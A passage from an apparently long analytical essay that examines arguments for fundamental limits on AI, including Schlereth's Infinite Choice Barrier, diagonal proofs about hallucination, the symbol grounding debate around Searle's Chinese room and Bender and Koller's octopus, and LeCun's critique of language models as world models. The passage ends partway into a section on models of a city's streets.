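The dispute about D reflects a general difference between how hard a problem can be and how hard it usually is. Suppose a host wants to seat guests at two tables and has a list of conditions, such as "either Anna or Ben sits at the first table, or Clara sits at the second". This is a satisfiability problem, or SAT, and it is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast on every possible list. But a fast method always works if no condition mentions more than two guests, so one has to look at a particular list to find out whether it is hard. Guerzhoy compares the Ingenia argument to calling one particular list hopeless because SAT in general is NP-complete.

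The essayist Gwern objects to arguments from complexity theory that AI won't greatly outperform people. He says these arguments leave out extra resources, constant factors and the large returns that a small advantage in intelligence can bring.

Some problems are hard in typical cases as well as in the worst ones. Cryptographers rely on functions that are easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, almost always infeasible to reverse. A sceptic could therefore strengthen their case by showing that ordinary work contains something as unpredictable as a cipher without its key, but they would also have to explain how people learn it.

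Guerzhoy sorted the better-known arguments against language models by the kind of limit they rely on, and found that many that seemed to be about computation in general were really about learnability. On this reading, the sceptic accepts that a network could do the task but denies that it could learn to do it from a feasible amount of data. Guerzhoy also found that even the arguments that can be stated precisely are far from proof, usually because nobody has a good enough theory of human cognition or because the known results cover only the worst case.

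### The Infinite Choice Barrier

Max Schlereth's Infinite Choice Barrier, from 2025, is meant to cover every algorithm, regardless of how anyone builds or trains it. He takes a set X of decision problems and a function Φ(x) that gives the best answer to each problem x. A policy π is a program that always stops and gives an answer, and a loss function measures how far that answer is from the best one. According to the theorem, for any ε > 0 there is some problem x in X for which

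Loss(π(x), Φ(x)) ≥ ε

He assumes that X is infinite in a way that no program can list, and that the loss depends on what the answers mean.

The proof uses Rice's theorem, which Brcic and Yampolskiy describe as a generalisation of Turing's result about halting. The theorem is about properties of what a program computes, such as always returning an even number. If some programs have the property and others lack it, no program can correctly tell, for every possible program, whether that program has it. Schlereth applies this to the property of being within ε of the best answer on every problem. Rice's theorem implies that no program can reliably detect this property, and he infers that no program has it.

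This doesn't follow. No checker can recognise every program that doubles its input, for example, because a programmer can disguise doubling in endlessly many ways, but writing a program that doubles its input takes one line. The proof also undermines its own conclusion, because Rice's theorem applies only to properties that at least one program has. If the theorem applies to being near-optimal everywhere, then some program is near-optimal everywhere, which Schlereth set out to deny.

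The theorem is also false as stated. If the best answer to every problem in X is "yes", a program that always answers "yes" never incurs a loss. If the loss can never exceed 1, no problem gives a loss of 2. A version of the theorem is true if Φ is something no program can compute, such as whether an arbitrary program halts, since every policy will then get some problem wrong. But this is essentially Turing's result from 1936, and a system that gets some problem wrong may still match or outperform people at nearly everything.

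Schlereth also derives three more specific limits. The first, semantic closure, is that a system with a finite set of symbols cannot represent a concept outside that set. His example is an AI that knows only Newton's physics and lacks the concept of relative time. But Einstein introduced that concept with words and symbols that Newton's followers already had. He defined two distant clocks as synchronised if light takes as long, by those clocks, to travel from the first to the second as to return. A finite alphabet allows infinitely many sentences, some of which define new terms. Whether a machine would come up with the right sentence is a serious question about forming concepts, but we can't settle it from the size of the machine's alphabet.

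The second, the frame innovation barrier, is the claim that a system working by one set of rules cannot construct another. Computers routinely construct new sets of rules. A program can store Euclid's axioms as data, replace the one about parallel lines, and derive theorems of a different geometry. The processor follows its own rules throughout, just as a geometer's neurons obey the same laws of physics when she replaces that axiom.

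The third, statistical breakdown, is about quantities with extreme outliers, such as the sizes of fortunes. Schlereth considers a probability density that falls in proportion to x^(−α), with α at most 1, and says that its mean and variance are infinite, so learning cannot converge. No such distribution exists over an unlimited range, because the total area under a probability density has to be 1 and the area under this curve is infinite.

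He may have meant the tail index, which describes how fast the chance of exceeding x falls. The simplest example is a Pareto distribution with tail index 1. Suppose every flood in some region does at least €1 million of damage, and that the chance of damage above x million is 1/x. The density is then 1/x², and the area under it from 1 upwards is 1, as it should be. The mean is

∫₁^∞ x · (1/x²) dx = ∫₁^∞ (1/x) dx = ∞

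so the average of past floods never settles down, because sooner or later a flood comes along that outweighs all the earlier ones. But the median is easy to find. Setting 1/x equal to a half gives x = 2, so half of all floods do less than €2 million of damage, twice the minimum. Ninety-nine per cent do less than €100 million. An insurer who caps her payments at €100 million per flood can expect to pay €(1 + ln 100) million, or about €5.6 million, on average. She can learn all of this from ordinary records, although she can't learn a mean that doesn't exist.

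Schlereth also claims that entropy, which measures how unpredictable a quantity is on average, becomes undefined for such tails. A sequel appeared on the forum Hacker News, where ICBTheory, in *AGI is Mathematically Impossible 2*, wrote that AGI systems will "structurally collapse" under certain semantic conditions, and that lack of computing power is not the reason. For the floods the entropy is finite. The logarithm of the damage has an average of 1, so the entropy is

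−∫₁^∞ (1/x²) ln(1/x²) dx = 2 ∫₁^∞ (ln x)/x² dx = 2

in natural units, or about 2.9 bits. It stays finite for every Pareto distribution, however small the tail index, as long as it is above zero. Extreme outliers do make prediction harder, and they can ruin methods that rely on averages. They do this to human forecasters as well.

Even if the theorem were sound, Schlereth would need to explain why it doesn't apply to people. He says that people often decide, perhaps wrongly, where systems keep computing. But he defined a policy as a program that always stops and answers, so his theorem is about systems that decide. A programmer can also make any search stop after ten seconds and return the best answer so far. If people count as intelligent although they sometimes choose badly, then sometimes choosing badly doesn't show that a machine lacks intelligence.

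### Errors that no model can avoid

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* that no language model can be entirely free of hallucination, the production of fluent but false statements. This is a more modest claim than that AGI is impossible. In their proofs, any wrong output counts as a hallucination.

Their first argument is a diagonal one, of a kind that goes back to Georg Cantor's work on infinite sets. They put all the models of some class in a numbered list, put all possible questions in another, and then construct a set of correct answers on which every model fails. The start of the construction could look like this, with the answers that matter in italics:

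| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | *yes* | no | no |
| Model 1 | no | *no* | yes |
| Model 2 | yes | yes | *yes* |
| Correct answer | no | yes | no |

The proof numbers the models and defines the correct answer to question 0 as the opposite of model 0's answer, the correct answer to question 1 as the opposite of model 1's answer, and so on. Every model therefore gets at least one question wrong. More training doesn't prevent this, because the list can include each model at every stage of its training. Adding a second model to check the first doesn't prevent it either, because the pair is another system that makes mistakes.

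The argument is valid, but it is odd to call the answers it constructs the truth. Mohsin and colleagues choose these "correct answers" after seeing the models' replies, whereas a fact like the capital of France does not depend on what any model answers. A program can also compute these answers by running the right model and reversing its reply, so a system outside the list could get every question right. The proof shows that each list of models misses something, but leaves open whether there is a single question that every model gets wrong. Mohsin and colleagues note that the true answers have to come from outside the list.

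They also claim that each model fails infinitely often. The printed proof assigns question k to the model numbered k mod (k + 1), the remainder after dividing k by k + 1. This is always k, so the construction guarantees only one failure per model, as before. The claim is still correct, because the proof works if the questions go to models 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, returning to every model infinitely often.

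The third theorem of Mohsin and colleagues is about a fixed question, whether a given program will eventually stop. They observe that users ask language models similar questions in everyday work, such as whether a loop in their code will end. Suppose a model that always answers yes or no made only finitely many mistakes. A programmer could then write a table of corrections, and the model together with its table would answer correctly for every program. Turing proved that no program can do this, so the model must make infinitely many mistakes.

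The model in this theorem has to answer yes or no. A system that may also say "I can't tell", as a careful programmer would, can avoid false answers altogether. For example, it could run the program for a minute, report that it stops if it does, and otherwise say "I can't tell". Mohsin and colleagues say that refusing to answer "reveals incompleteness". That is true, but incompleteness is a different fault from hallucination and usually a less harmful one.

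A system can fail on infinitely many inputs and still fail very rarely in use. A spelling checker that fails only on words of more than a million letters makes infinitely many mistakes, but nobody writes words that long. Neither the diagonal argument nor the halting argument lets us estimate how often a model errs on the questions people ask it.

Mohsin and colleagues' argument about arbitrary facts comes closer to explaining ordinary errors. There are 2^1,000 possible answer keys to a thousand yes-or-no questions, and short programs can reproduce only a small share of them. If the answers follow no pattern, a model has to store each one separately, and it can store only those in its training data. Birthdays are roughly like this. Learning a million people's birthdays doesn't help a model predict the next million, and if it always gives a date, it will usually be wrong about the ones it hasn't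 learned. But a biographer can't work out a stranger's birthday either and has to look it up, which a system with a search tool can also do.

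## Whether a system trained on text can refer to the world

When a person writes "the kettle is boiling", the sentence is about a kettle. Some sceptics argue that the same sentence from a language model is about nothing, because the model has only processed text and has had no contact with kettles. They say the model lacks grounding, which is whatever connects a system's words or internal states to the things they are about.

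### The Chinese room and the Chinese dictionary

In 1980 John Searle asked his readers to imagine a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with an English rulebook. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He looks up the shapes of the characters, copies out the ones the rulebook prescribes, and passes them back. The rulebook is so good that the people outside think they are writing to a native speaker, but the man still understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding, since the man does everything a computer does when it runs one.

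Critics replied that the man is only one part of the system, and that the room as a whole may understand Chinese, just as a Chinese speaker understands it though no single neuron in their brain does. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Other critics suggested putting the program in a robot with cameras and arms. Searle thought the cameras would only send in more symbols, and the man would need more rules to handle them.

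Even if Searle is right that the room understands nothing, he stipulates that its answers are as good as a native speaker's, so his argument can't explain why a machine would fail at a task. Bishop (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning wont fix it*, nevertheless uses the argument to explain AI systems' mistakes, such as self-driving car crashes. He thinks they happen because nothing that merely computes can understand. Bui's argument, which also draws on the Chinese room, has the same problem.

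Ten years after Searle, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed a narrower question, which he called the symbol grounding problem. Suppose someone who speaks no language has to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. She looks up a word and finds other characters, then looks those up and finds more. However long she goes on, she never gets from the characters to the things they stand for.

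Harnad was more hopeful than Searle. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that he aimed the symbol grounding problem only at programs that manipulate symbols by rules, and that he proposed a solution. A neural network would learn to recognise some basic kinds of objects through the senses, and the program would define its other symbols in terms of those. For example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes can recognise her first zebra from the description "a horse with stripes".

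### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, applied the argument to language models. They call the marks and sounds of a language its form, and define meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, above all what a speaker intends to communicate. They argue that a system trained only on form "has a priori no way to learn ...".

Their main illustration is a story about two people, A and B, who live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything above the water, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict how B will respond to almost anything A writes. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place. A suspects nothing during small talk. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B's attempt to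 build it went. The octopus can't build one, though vague praise may be enough to keep A fooled. Finally, A writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to fight it off with a few sticks. The octopus has never connected the words "bear" or "stick" with anything in the world, so it can't give useful advice, and the deception ends.

Bender and Koller gave the bear problem to GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. One of its five replies was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. They also had it complete "Three plus five equals". Four of its replies were seven, six, ten and five, and another had no number. They wrote that GPT-2 could not solve such problems, and that they would argue the same of "any pure LM".

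This prediction failed. In *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* (2024), Guerzhoy cites an experiment in which small transformers learned to add whole numbers. Current chatbots also give sensible advice about bears. Bender and Koller had argued that the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies, because people keep coming up with new things to say. But a network can instead learn a rule that covers cases outside its training text, just as a child who has learned to carry the one can add numbers she has never seen together.

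Bender and Koller's argument also changes when they discuss translation. Some programs learn to translate between two languages using separate collections of text in each, without seeing any translated sentences. Bender and Koller admit that if these programs became as accurate as ordinary ones, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but they add that it might only show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. If they can say this about every success, their claim no longer predicts that a machine will fail at anything. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) similarly argues that, on Bender and Koller's account, systems dealing only with form fail to understand by definition.

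Some evidence from children suggests that exposure to a language is not enough to learn it. Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it, and toddlers learned a new word from someone who was looking at the same object with them but not from a voice behind a screen. These findings are good evidence about how children learn but weaker evidence about what text contains, because a language model trains on far more language than a person could hear in a lifetime and may learn by a method that would not work for a toddler.

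Bender has since maintained her claim about meaning. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), which she co-wrote, describes a language model as stitching together pieces of language without any reference to meaning. In a 2023 essay, she asked readers to imagine being locked in the National Library of Thailand with no books that contained pictures or text in another language. A reader who knew no Thai could spend years learning which characters tend to follow which, but Bender argues that the reader would still need something besides the characters to find out what any of them meant. The library poses the same problem as Harnad's dictionary but contains much more text, so the question is how much difference the extra text makes.

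### What the relations between words can settle

In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), the psychologist Steven Piantadosi and the AI researcher Felix Hill argue that a concept gets much of its meaning from how it relates to other concepts. In chess, for example, knowing what a bishop is means knowing how it moves, what it can capture and roughly what it is worth, and the carved piece of wood hardly matters. Text contains a lot of information about relations like these. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that one has to examine how a model's internal states relate to each other to tell whether it has captured meaning, and that knowing it was trained to predict words isn't enough.

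In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2023), the philosopher David Chalmers similarly argues that a being without any senses could still think, for instance about mathematics. If so, a language model's lack of eyes and ears doesn't by itself show that it can't think. His argument leaves open how well such a being could think about physical objects such as kettles, which an AGI also has to deal with.

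Guerzhoy suggests how the octopus might get from the relations between words to the things they refer to. He compares it to the early astronomers, who tried to predict the movements of lights in the sky without knowing what the lights were or why they moved. Many theories would fit the messages on the cable, just as many fitted the movements in the sky, but an inductive bias towards simple theories (Occam's razor) would let the octopus discard nearly all of them. The octopus might notice that certain words come up when the tide turns, work out which words are about tides, and then move on to conversations about the moon and physics. Even if it couldn't feel the tides, it might recognise a number such as π, which has the same value under the sea.

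The octopus can't run experiments on the islands, but Guerzhoy notes that Kepler also relied on observations made by someone else, Tycho Brahe. However, Kepler could see Mars for himself, while the octopus can't see bears. Guerzhoy concludes only that we have no clear reason to think the octopus must fail.

Simplicity can't always decide between two readings of a message. In the 1960s Martin Gardner described what he called the Ozma problem. Suppose we exchange radio messages with beings on a distant planet and want to explain which side we call "left". We can tell them that left is the opposite of right, that the human heart sits slightly to the left, and that most people write with their right hand. They could still take "left" to mean right and picture us as our own mirror images. Every message would make sense under either reading, and neither reading is simpler.

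Physicists found a solution in 1957, when Chien-Shiung Wu and her colleagues reported that radioactive cobalt in a magnetic field gives off more electrons in one direction than in the other, which would not happen if the laws of physics were the same for left and right. We could send the distant beings instructions for the experiment, but they would have to carry it out themselves, because a description of the result would contain the same ambiguous words.

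Text alone does leave some reference open, as Bender and Koller claim, but the practical damage may be small. A language model that had left and right swapped would never make a mistake about them in writing. It would make one when steering a robot, and a single correction could then fix it. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested something close to this in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (2022). They showed language models what a word such as "left" meant in a small grid world written out as text, then tested related words such as "right". The smaller models struggled, but the largest version of GPT-3 got several of the untaught words right. They did the same with colour words and the numbers that computers use for colours. The large model seems to have learned from text how directions relate to one another, and how colours do, so it needed only a few examples to connect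 the words to the grid or the colour numbers.

This won't work equally well for everything. Books contain plenty about eggs but very little about exactly how hard to grip one, so a robot may need a lot of practice with eggs rather than a single correction.

### Reference at second hand

Coelho Mollo and Millière think a language model can refer to things even before anyone connects it to a robot. They restate Harnad's problem for neural networks, which compute with vectors (lists of numbers) where older programs used symbols, and call it the vector grounding problem. Part of the confusion, they argue, comes from using "grounding" for five different connections:

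| Kind of grounding | What it connects the word "dog" to |
|---|---|
| Referential | Dogs |
| Sensorimotor | The system's own sensory images of dogs |
| Relational | Other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | What the other person in a conversation means by "dog" |
| Epistemic | Facts about dogs in a store of knowledge |

They hold that only referential grounding solves the problem, because the other kinds of grounding connect one representation to another. This counts against Harnad's own solution, because if a system links the word "dog" to an image in its memory, something still has to make that image represent a dog.

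Coelho Mollo and Millière adopt theories of representation on which an internal state can refer to something only if it meets two conditions. It must carry information about the thing because of a causal link, as smoke carries information about fire. It must also have the function of carrying that information, which it gets from a history of selection or learning. Hearts, for example, have the function of pumping blood because pumping blood kept animals with hearts alive. Having a function makes error possible. Some cells in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges, so they are in error when they respond to a drawing that merely suggests an edge.

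A language model meets the causal condition indirectly. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can talk about it because what they have heard and read goes back to people who have handled it. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard the model as one more link in this chain. If second-hand contact lets a newspaper reader refer to uranium, it is hard to see why it could never let a model do so.

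The condition about function is harder to meet, since pretraining rewards a model only for predicting the right token. Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on later training. If judges compare pairs of answers and always choose the one with fewer falsehoods, and developers train the model to produce more answers like those chosen, the training favours internal states that track the facts. Whether an answer about Everest's height counts as right then depends on the mountain's actual height rather than on which words usually follow "Everest". More tentatively, they argue that pretraining alone can have this effect in limited domains such as board games.

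Human judges are a weak point in this argument, because they choose what they believe to be true, and training reinforces any mistake they all share. Reinforcement learning on programming tasks is a stronger case, because the check is whether the program runs. The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod also objects that it would be odd if such a minor stage of training determined whether a model has meaning, when pretraining produces most of what is impressive about these models. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that impressive performance has little to do with reference. Quite simple animals have internal states that refer to things, and a complex system might produce impressive output without referring to anything.

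Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that if an untrained model's random starting parameters happened to be identical to those of a fully trained one, the untrained model would still refer to nothing, because it has no training history. But it would give the same answers as the trained model and steer a robot in the same way, so reference in this sense can't be what separates a system that can do a job from one that can't. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that their grounded models understand anything, which led *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) to question what successful grounding achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding.

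### Pictures, instruments and feedback

Bender and Koller leave open whether a computer could learn meaning from richer data. In their example, a model trains on English text and, separately, on photographs without captions, and is then asked how many of the dogs in a picture are jumping. They call this test ridiculous and unfair, and argue that the model fails because nothing in its training connected the words with the pictures. They also concede that a model might learn what Java programs mean if its training data included tests that pair inputs with correct outputs and its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret those tests.

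Developers now train models on text and pictures together and let them run the programs they write, which supplies most of what text-only training lacked. The octopus argument in its original form therefore applies to few of today's leading systems.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that whether a camera helps a system refer to the world depends on how its developers train it. OpenAI's CLIP learned to connect words with images, but its training rewarded only matching photographs with their captions. In a robot system called SayCan, a language model broke spoken requests into steps, and a separate controller carried them out. The robot's successes and failures never changed the language model, so its words were no better grounded than before. RT-2 is a better candidate for grounding because its developers trained the network itself to turn camera images and instructions into movements that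 achieve a goal.

One way to test whether a system's words depend on what is in front of the camera is to show it something that contradicts the text it trained on. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues did this in *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025). They altered pictures of familiar things across seven domains, for example by giving a dog a fifth leg or adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, and asked leading models to count the legs or stripes. The models could state the usual numbers, but their average accuracy on the altered pictures was about 17 per cent, and they tended to give the usual number instead.

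This is a failure of grounding, and it would matter in a factory, where a system that reports what a part usually looks like would miss the defects. But it doesn't look like a structural barrier, because the fifth leg is visible in the picture, and a model that crops the image and counts leg by leg has the information it needs to answer correctly. The models also date from the first half of 2025, several generations ago.

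*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models' lack of senses shows in how they rate words. The models rated about 4,400 words that thousands of people had already rated on many scales, such as how pleasant a thing is, how strongly one experiences it by smell, and how much one uses one's hands or feet with it. The models' ratings matched people's most closely on scales unrelated to the senses or movement, less closely on sensory scales, and least closely on movement scales. Models also trained on images came closer to people's ratings on scales related to vision.

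We would expect this pattern if text leaves out part of what people know through their bodies and pictures supply some of it. But giving ratings like people's is different from referring to things. A woman blind from birth may rate "scarlet" differently from a sighted person, yet when she says her sister's coat is scarlet, she is talking about the colour and may well be right.

Some reference does require present contact with the object. A model working only from text can't pick out the chipped cup on a particular kitchen table, and neither can a friend on the telephone until somebody describes it. A model with a camera and an arm can reach for the cup, see that it has missed, and try again. Similarly, if an agent controlling a laboratory heater reports that a sample is at 80 degrees and the sample then cools, the agent can use the new thermometer reading to correct its report without waiting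 for anyone to write about the change.

### Whether any computation can refer

None of this would persuade Searle or Bishop, who object to computation itself. To them, the thermometer reading is another symbol, and the robot's arm movement is the result of another rule. Their claim is much broader than Bender and Koller's and has different consequences.

The claim that text alone does not determine what words refer to predicts particular mistakes, such as turning the wrong way or crushing an egg. This limit applies to systems trained only on text, and developers can remove it with sensors, examples and practice. The claim that no computation can refer applies to every program, whatever its sensors, but it predicts no mistakes, because the Chinese room makes none. It is a thesis about meaning, and a machine could meet the performance standard for AGI even if the thesis is true.

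In *Language writ large* (2025), Harnad denies that ChatGPT understands anything, because it has no direct sensory connection to the things its words stand for. But he admits that its abilities surprised him and that nobody can yet explain them. He suspects that the structure of language makes up for some of the missing connection when the body of text is large enough.

Anyone who argues that the thesis about meaning implies a barrier to AGI therefore has to name something a well-equipped robot couldn't do because its symbols meant nothing to it. One candidate is the ability to tell what matters, which some sceptics think requires a living body. Another is the ability to discover new basic concepts, which Lerchner thinks requires experience.

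## Whether prediction produces a model of the world

A robot can identify the right cup on a crowded table and still knock over the glass beside it. To avoid that, it has to predict what would happen if it moved its arm in different ways. Researchers call the internal representation that makes this prediction possible a world model. Developers don't build world models into language models by hand, so if a language model has one, it acquired it in training, mostly by learning to predict text.

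The best-known sceptic on this point is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025. Unlike Landgrebe and Smith, he thinks machines may well reach human-level intelligence, and he objects only to large language models. In February 2026 he told a summit in India that agents must predict the consequences of their actions and that "LLMs cannot do this", according to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*.

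LeCun is not always so categorical. In June he said better language models could be one path, though "kind of a slow way", according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026). That view implies no structural barrier, but by September he was telling students in Paris that LLMs were not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026).

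The meaning of "world model" also varies. For LeCun, it is whatever lets an agent predict the results of its own actions. Fei-Fei Li, the founder of World Labs, also includes how a garden looks from an angle no camera has captured. In AP's *All the world’s a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building ‘physical AI’* (2026), she calls the term one of the "most overloaded terms in AI". Only LeCun's sense matters for his argument, which has three parts.

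### How much text there is

In a talk in India, LeCun said that all the public text on the internet amounts to about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly what a child takes in through her eyes in her first four years. Eleven waking hours a day over four years is about 58 million seconds, so her eyes would supply about 1.7 million bytes a second. He concludes that training on text alone cannot produce human-level intelligence.

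The two quantities are about equal, so the comparison shows only that a huge library takes up as little storage as a small amount of video, not that text contains less than a child sees. Bytes measure storage rather than how much there is to learn. By this count, an hour of looking at a wall supplies about six billion bytes, while a page of a physics textbook takes up about three thousand. Children born blind get almost none of these visual bytes and still grow up generally intelligent. But they have touch, hearing and the use of their hands, so their case doesn't show that text would be enough.

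The argument is more convincing as a point about what people leave out of text, such as how hard to grip an egg. But that is a limitation of text as a source of data, and developers now use other sources too.

Speaking in Seoul in October, LeCun also pointed out that a teenager learns to drive in a few hours, while nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere (IT之家, *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, 2026). LeCun's point is that the teenager has already spent more than fifteen years watching and moving among solid objects. He thinks she brings a world model to her first lesson, and that machines need to acquire one in a similar way.

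### Predicting every detail

LeCun's second argument is about what developers train a network to predict. A generative model produces the missing data itself, such as the next word or the next frame of a video. He says this works for language because words are discrete, but fails for "continuous, noisy data".

A language model can list every possible next token and give each a probability. No model can list every possible next frame. Even a black-and-white picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 2^10,000 possible versions. Suppose a developer trains a network to give a single value for each pixel instead, and penalises it by the square of its error. The film shows a pencil balanced on its tip, which is equally likely to fall left or right. A pixel on the left will be 1 if the pencil lands there and 0 if it doesn't. If the network predicts p, its average penalty is

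½p² + ½(1 − p)²

which is smallest when p is a half. The best prediction is therefore two grey, half-transparent pencils, which is the one thing that can't happen.

Diffusion models avoid this problem. A diffusion model learns to remove random noise from pictures a little at a time, and in use it starts from pure noise. Different random starts produce different videos, so the pencil may fall left in one and right in another. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes a system that combines diffusion with a transformer and generates up to a minute of high-resolution video. Generative methods therefore no longer fail on continuous data, if failing means producing a blur.

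LeCun can still argue that such systems use most of their computation on details robots don't need, and that a convincing video can get the physics wrong. A robot that relies on the video to catch a ball will miss if it shows the ball bouncing ten per cent too high, an error a viewer won't notice. World Labs says its model helps simulate real scenes for robotics, but the company is describing its own product.

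Some developers combine the two approaches. WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026) describes a simulator from a university in Abu Dhabi that takes a scene and a written action. The simulator first predicts how an internal representation will change, then reconstructs the video so that researchers can compare the prediction with what really happens. Its makers report strong results for physical consistency and have released the model for others to check.

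### Errors that add up

LeCun's third argument, which he was making in talks by 2023, is about length. Suppose every token a language model writes has a chance e of taking the answer outside the range of correct answers. The chance that an answer of n tokens is still correct at the end is

(1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this is 0.999^1,000, or about 0.37. A model that gets one token in a thousand wrong would therefore get about 37 per cent of its thousand-token answers right, and about one in 22,000 of its ten-thousand-token answers.

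The arithmetic is correct, but it applies only if errors are independent and the model never recovers from one. Suppose a model writes a thousand answers of a thousand tokens each, with a thousand wrong tokens among them. If the errors are scattered independently, 37 per cent of the answers will be flawless, but with the same error rate per token, 99 per cent will be flawless if the errors are all in ten answers about a subject the model often gets wrong.

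Correction makes an even bigger difference. If the model corrects 99 of every 100 errors, the effective error rate falls to 0.00001, and the chance of a correct thousand-token answer rises from 37 to 99 per cent. Testing only the finished work also helps. If each attempt independently has a 37 per cent chance of success, and a reliable test identifies successes, ten attempts will produce at least one about 99 per cent of the time. Current systems do both when they reread their own reasoning and run the programs they write, and the tasks they can complete have been getting longer.

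*Grounded Scaling* (Ding and Wang, 2026) applies the same formula to errors that come from the environment. An agent buying parts may have to find suppliers, compare prices, ask about changes, negotiate, pay and check the delivery. If each of the six steps works 90 per cent of the time, the whole purchase succeeds on the first attempt with a probability of 0.9⁶, or about 53 per cent. Ding and Wang state that this figure assumes independent steps and no retries. They add that retries reduce the problem but don't remove it, because each one takes time and further queries.

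Some steps also can't be retried. An agent that sends a contract to the wrong person can't undo that by rereading its reasoning. For such steps the model has to predict the result before acting, which LeCun says it can't do. But errors add up outside language models too. The same formula applies to a clerk who makes one slip per thousand entries, and to any planner that uses a world model to predict one step, then feeds that prediction back in to predict the next.

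### Predicting a description

LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An embedding is the list of numbers into which a network turns an input, and a JEPA predicts the embedding of what comes next instead of the thing itself. For a robot arm that has to grip a cup, the method goes as follows:

1. A network called an encoder turns the current camera image into an embedding.
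2. The encoder does the same with the image taken a moment later.
3. A second network, the predictor, takes the first embedding together with the movement the arm made, and predicts the second embedding.
4. Training adjusts the networks to bring the prediction closer to the embedding of what the camera really saw.
5. In use, the system tries out many possible movements in the predictor and chooses those whose predicted result is closest to the goal.

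The embedding can leave out whatever is unpredictable, such as the flicker of light on the cup, and keep the distance between the cup and the gripper. But this kind of training has a useless solution in which the encoder gives every image the same embedding, so the predictor is always right and the robot learns nothing. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) prevents this by requiring the embeddings to follow a bell-shaped distribution that spreads equally in every direction, so they can't all be alike.

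Leaving out details also carries a risk. A robot reaching for a cup can ignore a gleam on the floor, but if the robot is about to walk across that floor, the gleam may be the only sign of spilled oil. Predicting embeddings lets a network ignore details, but the network still has to learn during training which ones to ignore.

The best-documented results come from V-JEPA 2, Meta's 1.2-billion-parameter model. According to TuttoTech's *Meta, l’IA che prevede il mondo* (2026), it learned first from more than a million hours of video, then from about 62 hours of data on robots and their movements. In two laboratories where it had never trained, it completed 65 to 80 per cent of tasks that involved picking up and placing unfamiliar objects. It planned up to thirty times faster than Cosmos, NVIDIA's generative world model. These results are promising, but they cover simple tasks in controlled settings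 and are far from general competence.

Long tasks have been harder. Balestriero reports that the new model's success rate was 89.7 per cent on tasks that involve contact between objects, up from 28.6 per cent for earlier JEPAs, but only 46.2 per cent on long tasks, up from 10.9 per cent. Another 2026 design, H-JEPA, stacks several predictors. The top one plans in a few large steps, and its predictions become goals for the one below, so no predictor has to predict many steps in a row. The design is meant to solve the problem of accumulating errors, which LeCun, one of its developers, also finds in language models.

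AMI Labs, the company LeCun founded after leaving Meta, has shown less. It has raised $1.03 billion, but LeCun says human-level systems won't arrive "next year", and his co-founder Michael Rabbat has said the company is still doing research and has no product or timetable to announce, according to Cadena 3's *Las empresas de modelos mundiales mantienen secretos sobre sus innovaciones tecnológicas*. JEPAs may turn out to be a better way to teach machines about the physical world, but that won't show that language models can't learn about it. Whether they can depends on what networks learn when they predict sequences, which researchers have tested directly.

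### The board inside the network

Othello is a game in which two players place discs on a 64-square board and flip any of the opponent's discs that they trap in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer on lists of moves from about 20 million randomly generated games. The lists contained only the names of squares, and the network never received the rules or a picture of a board. After training, it predicted legal moves with an error rate of 0.01 per cent.

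To find out how, Li's group trained a small second network, called a probe, to work out from the first network's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong on fewer than 2 per cent of squares, compared with about a quarter when it used the activity of an untrained transformer.

A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so the researchers also changed the network's internal activity until the probe's output showed that one disc had flipped. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. This worked even for arrangements of discs that no legal game could produce, which could not have appeared in training. The network was therefore using something like a board to predict moves, although it had been trained only to predict the next item in a list.

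This refutes the claim that predicting sequences can never produce a model of what lies behind them. But Othello is a tiny world with fixed rules and no noise, and the list of moves completely determines the board.

### A city with impossible streets

A network that nearly always predicts a legal next step may still have no model of the world. Suppose players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for a thousand, until every column is full. A program that picks a column at random has no model of the board, but it makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions because a column is closed only when it is full.

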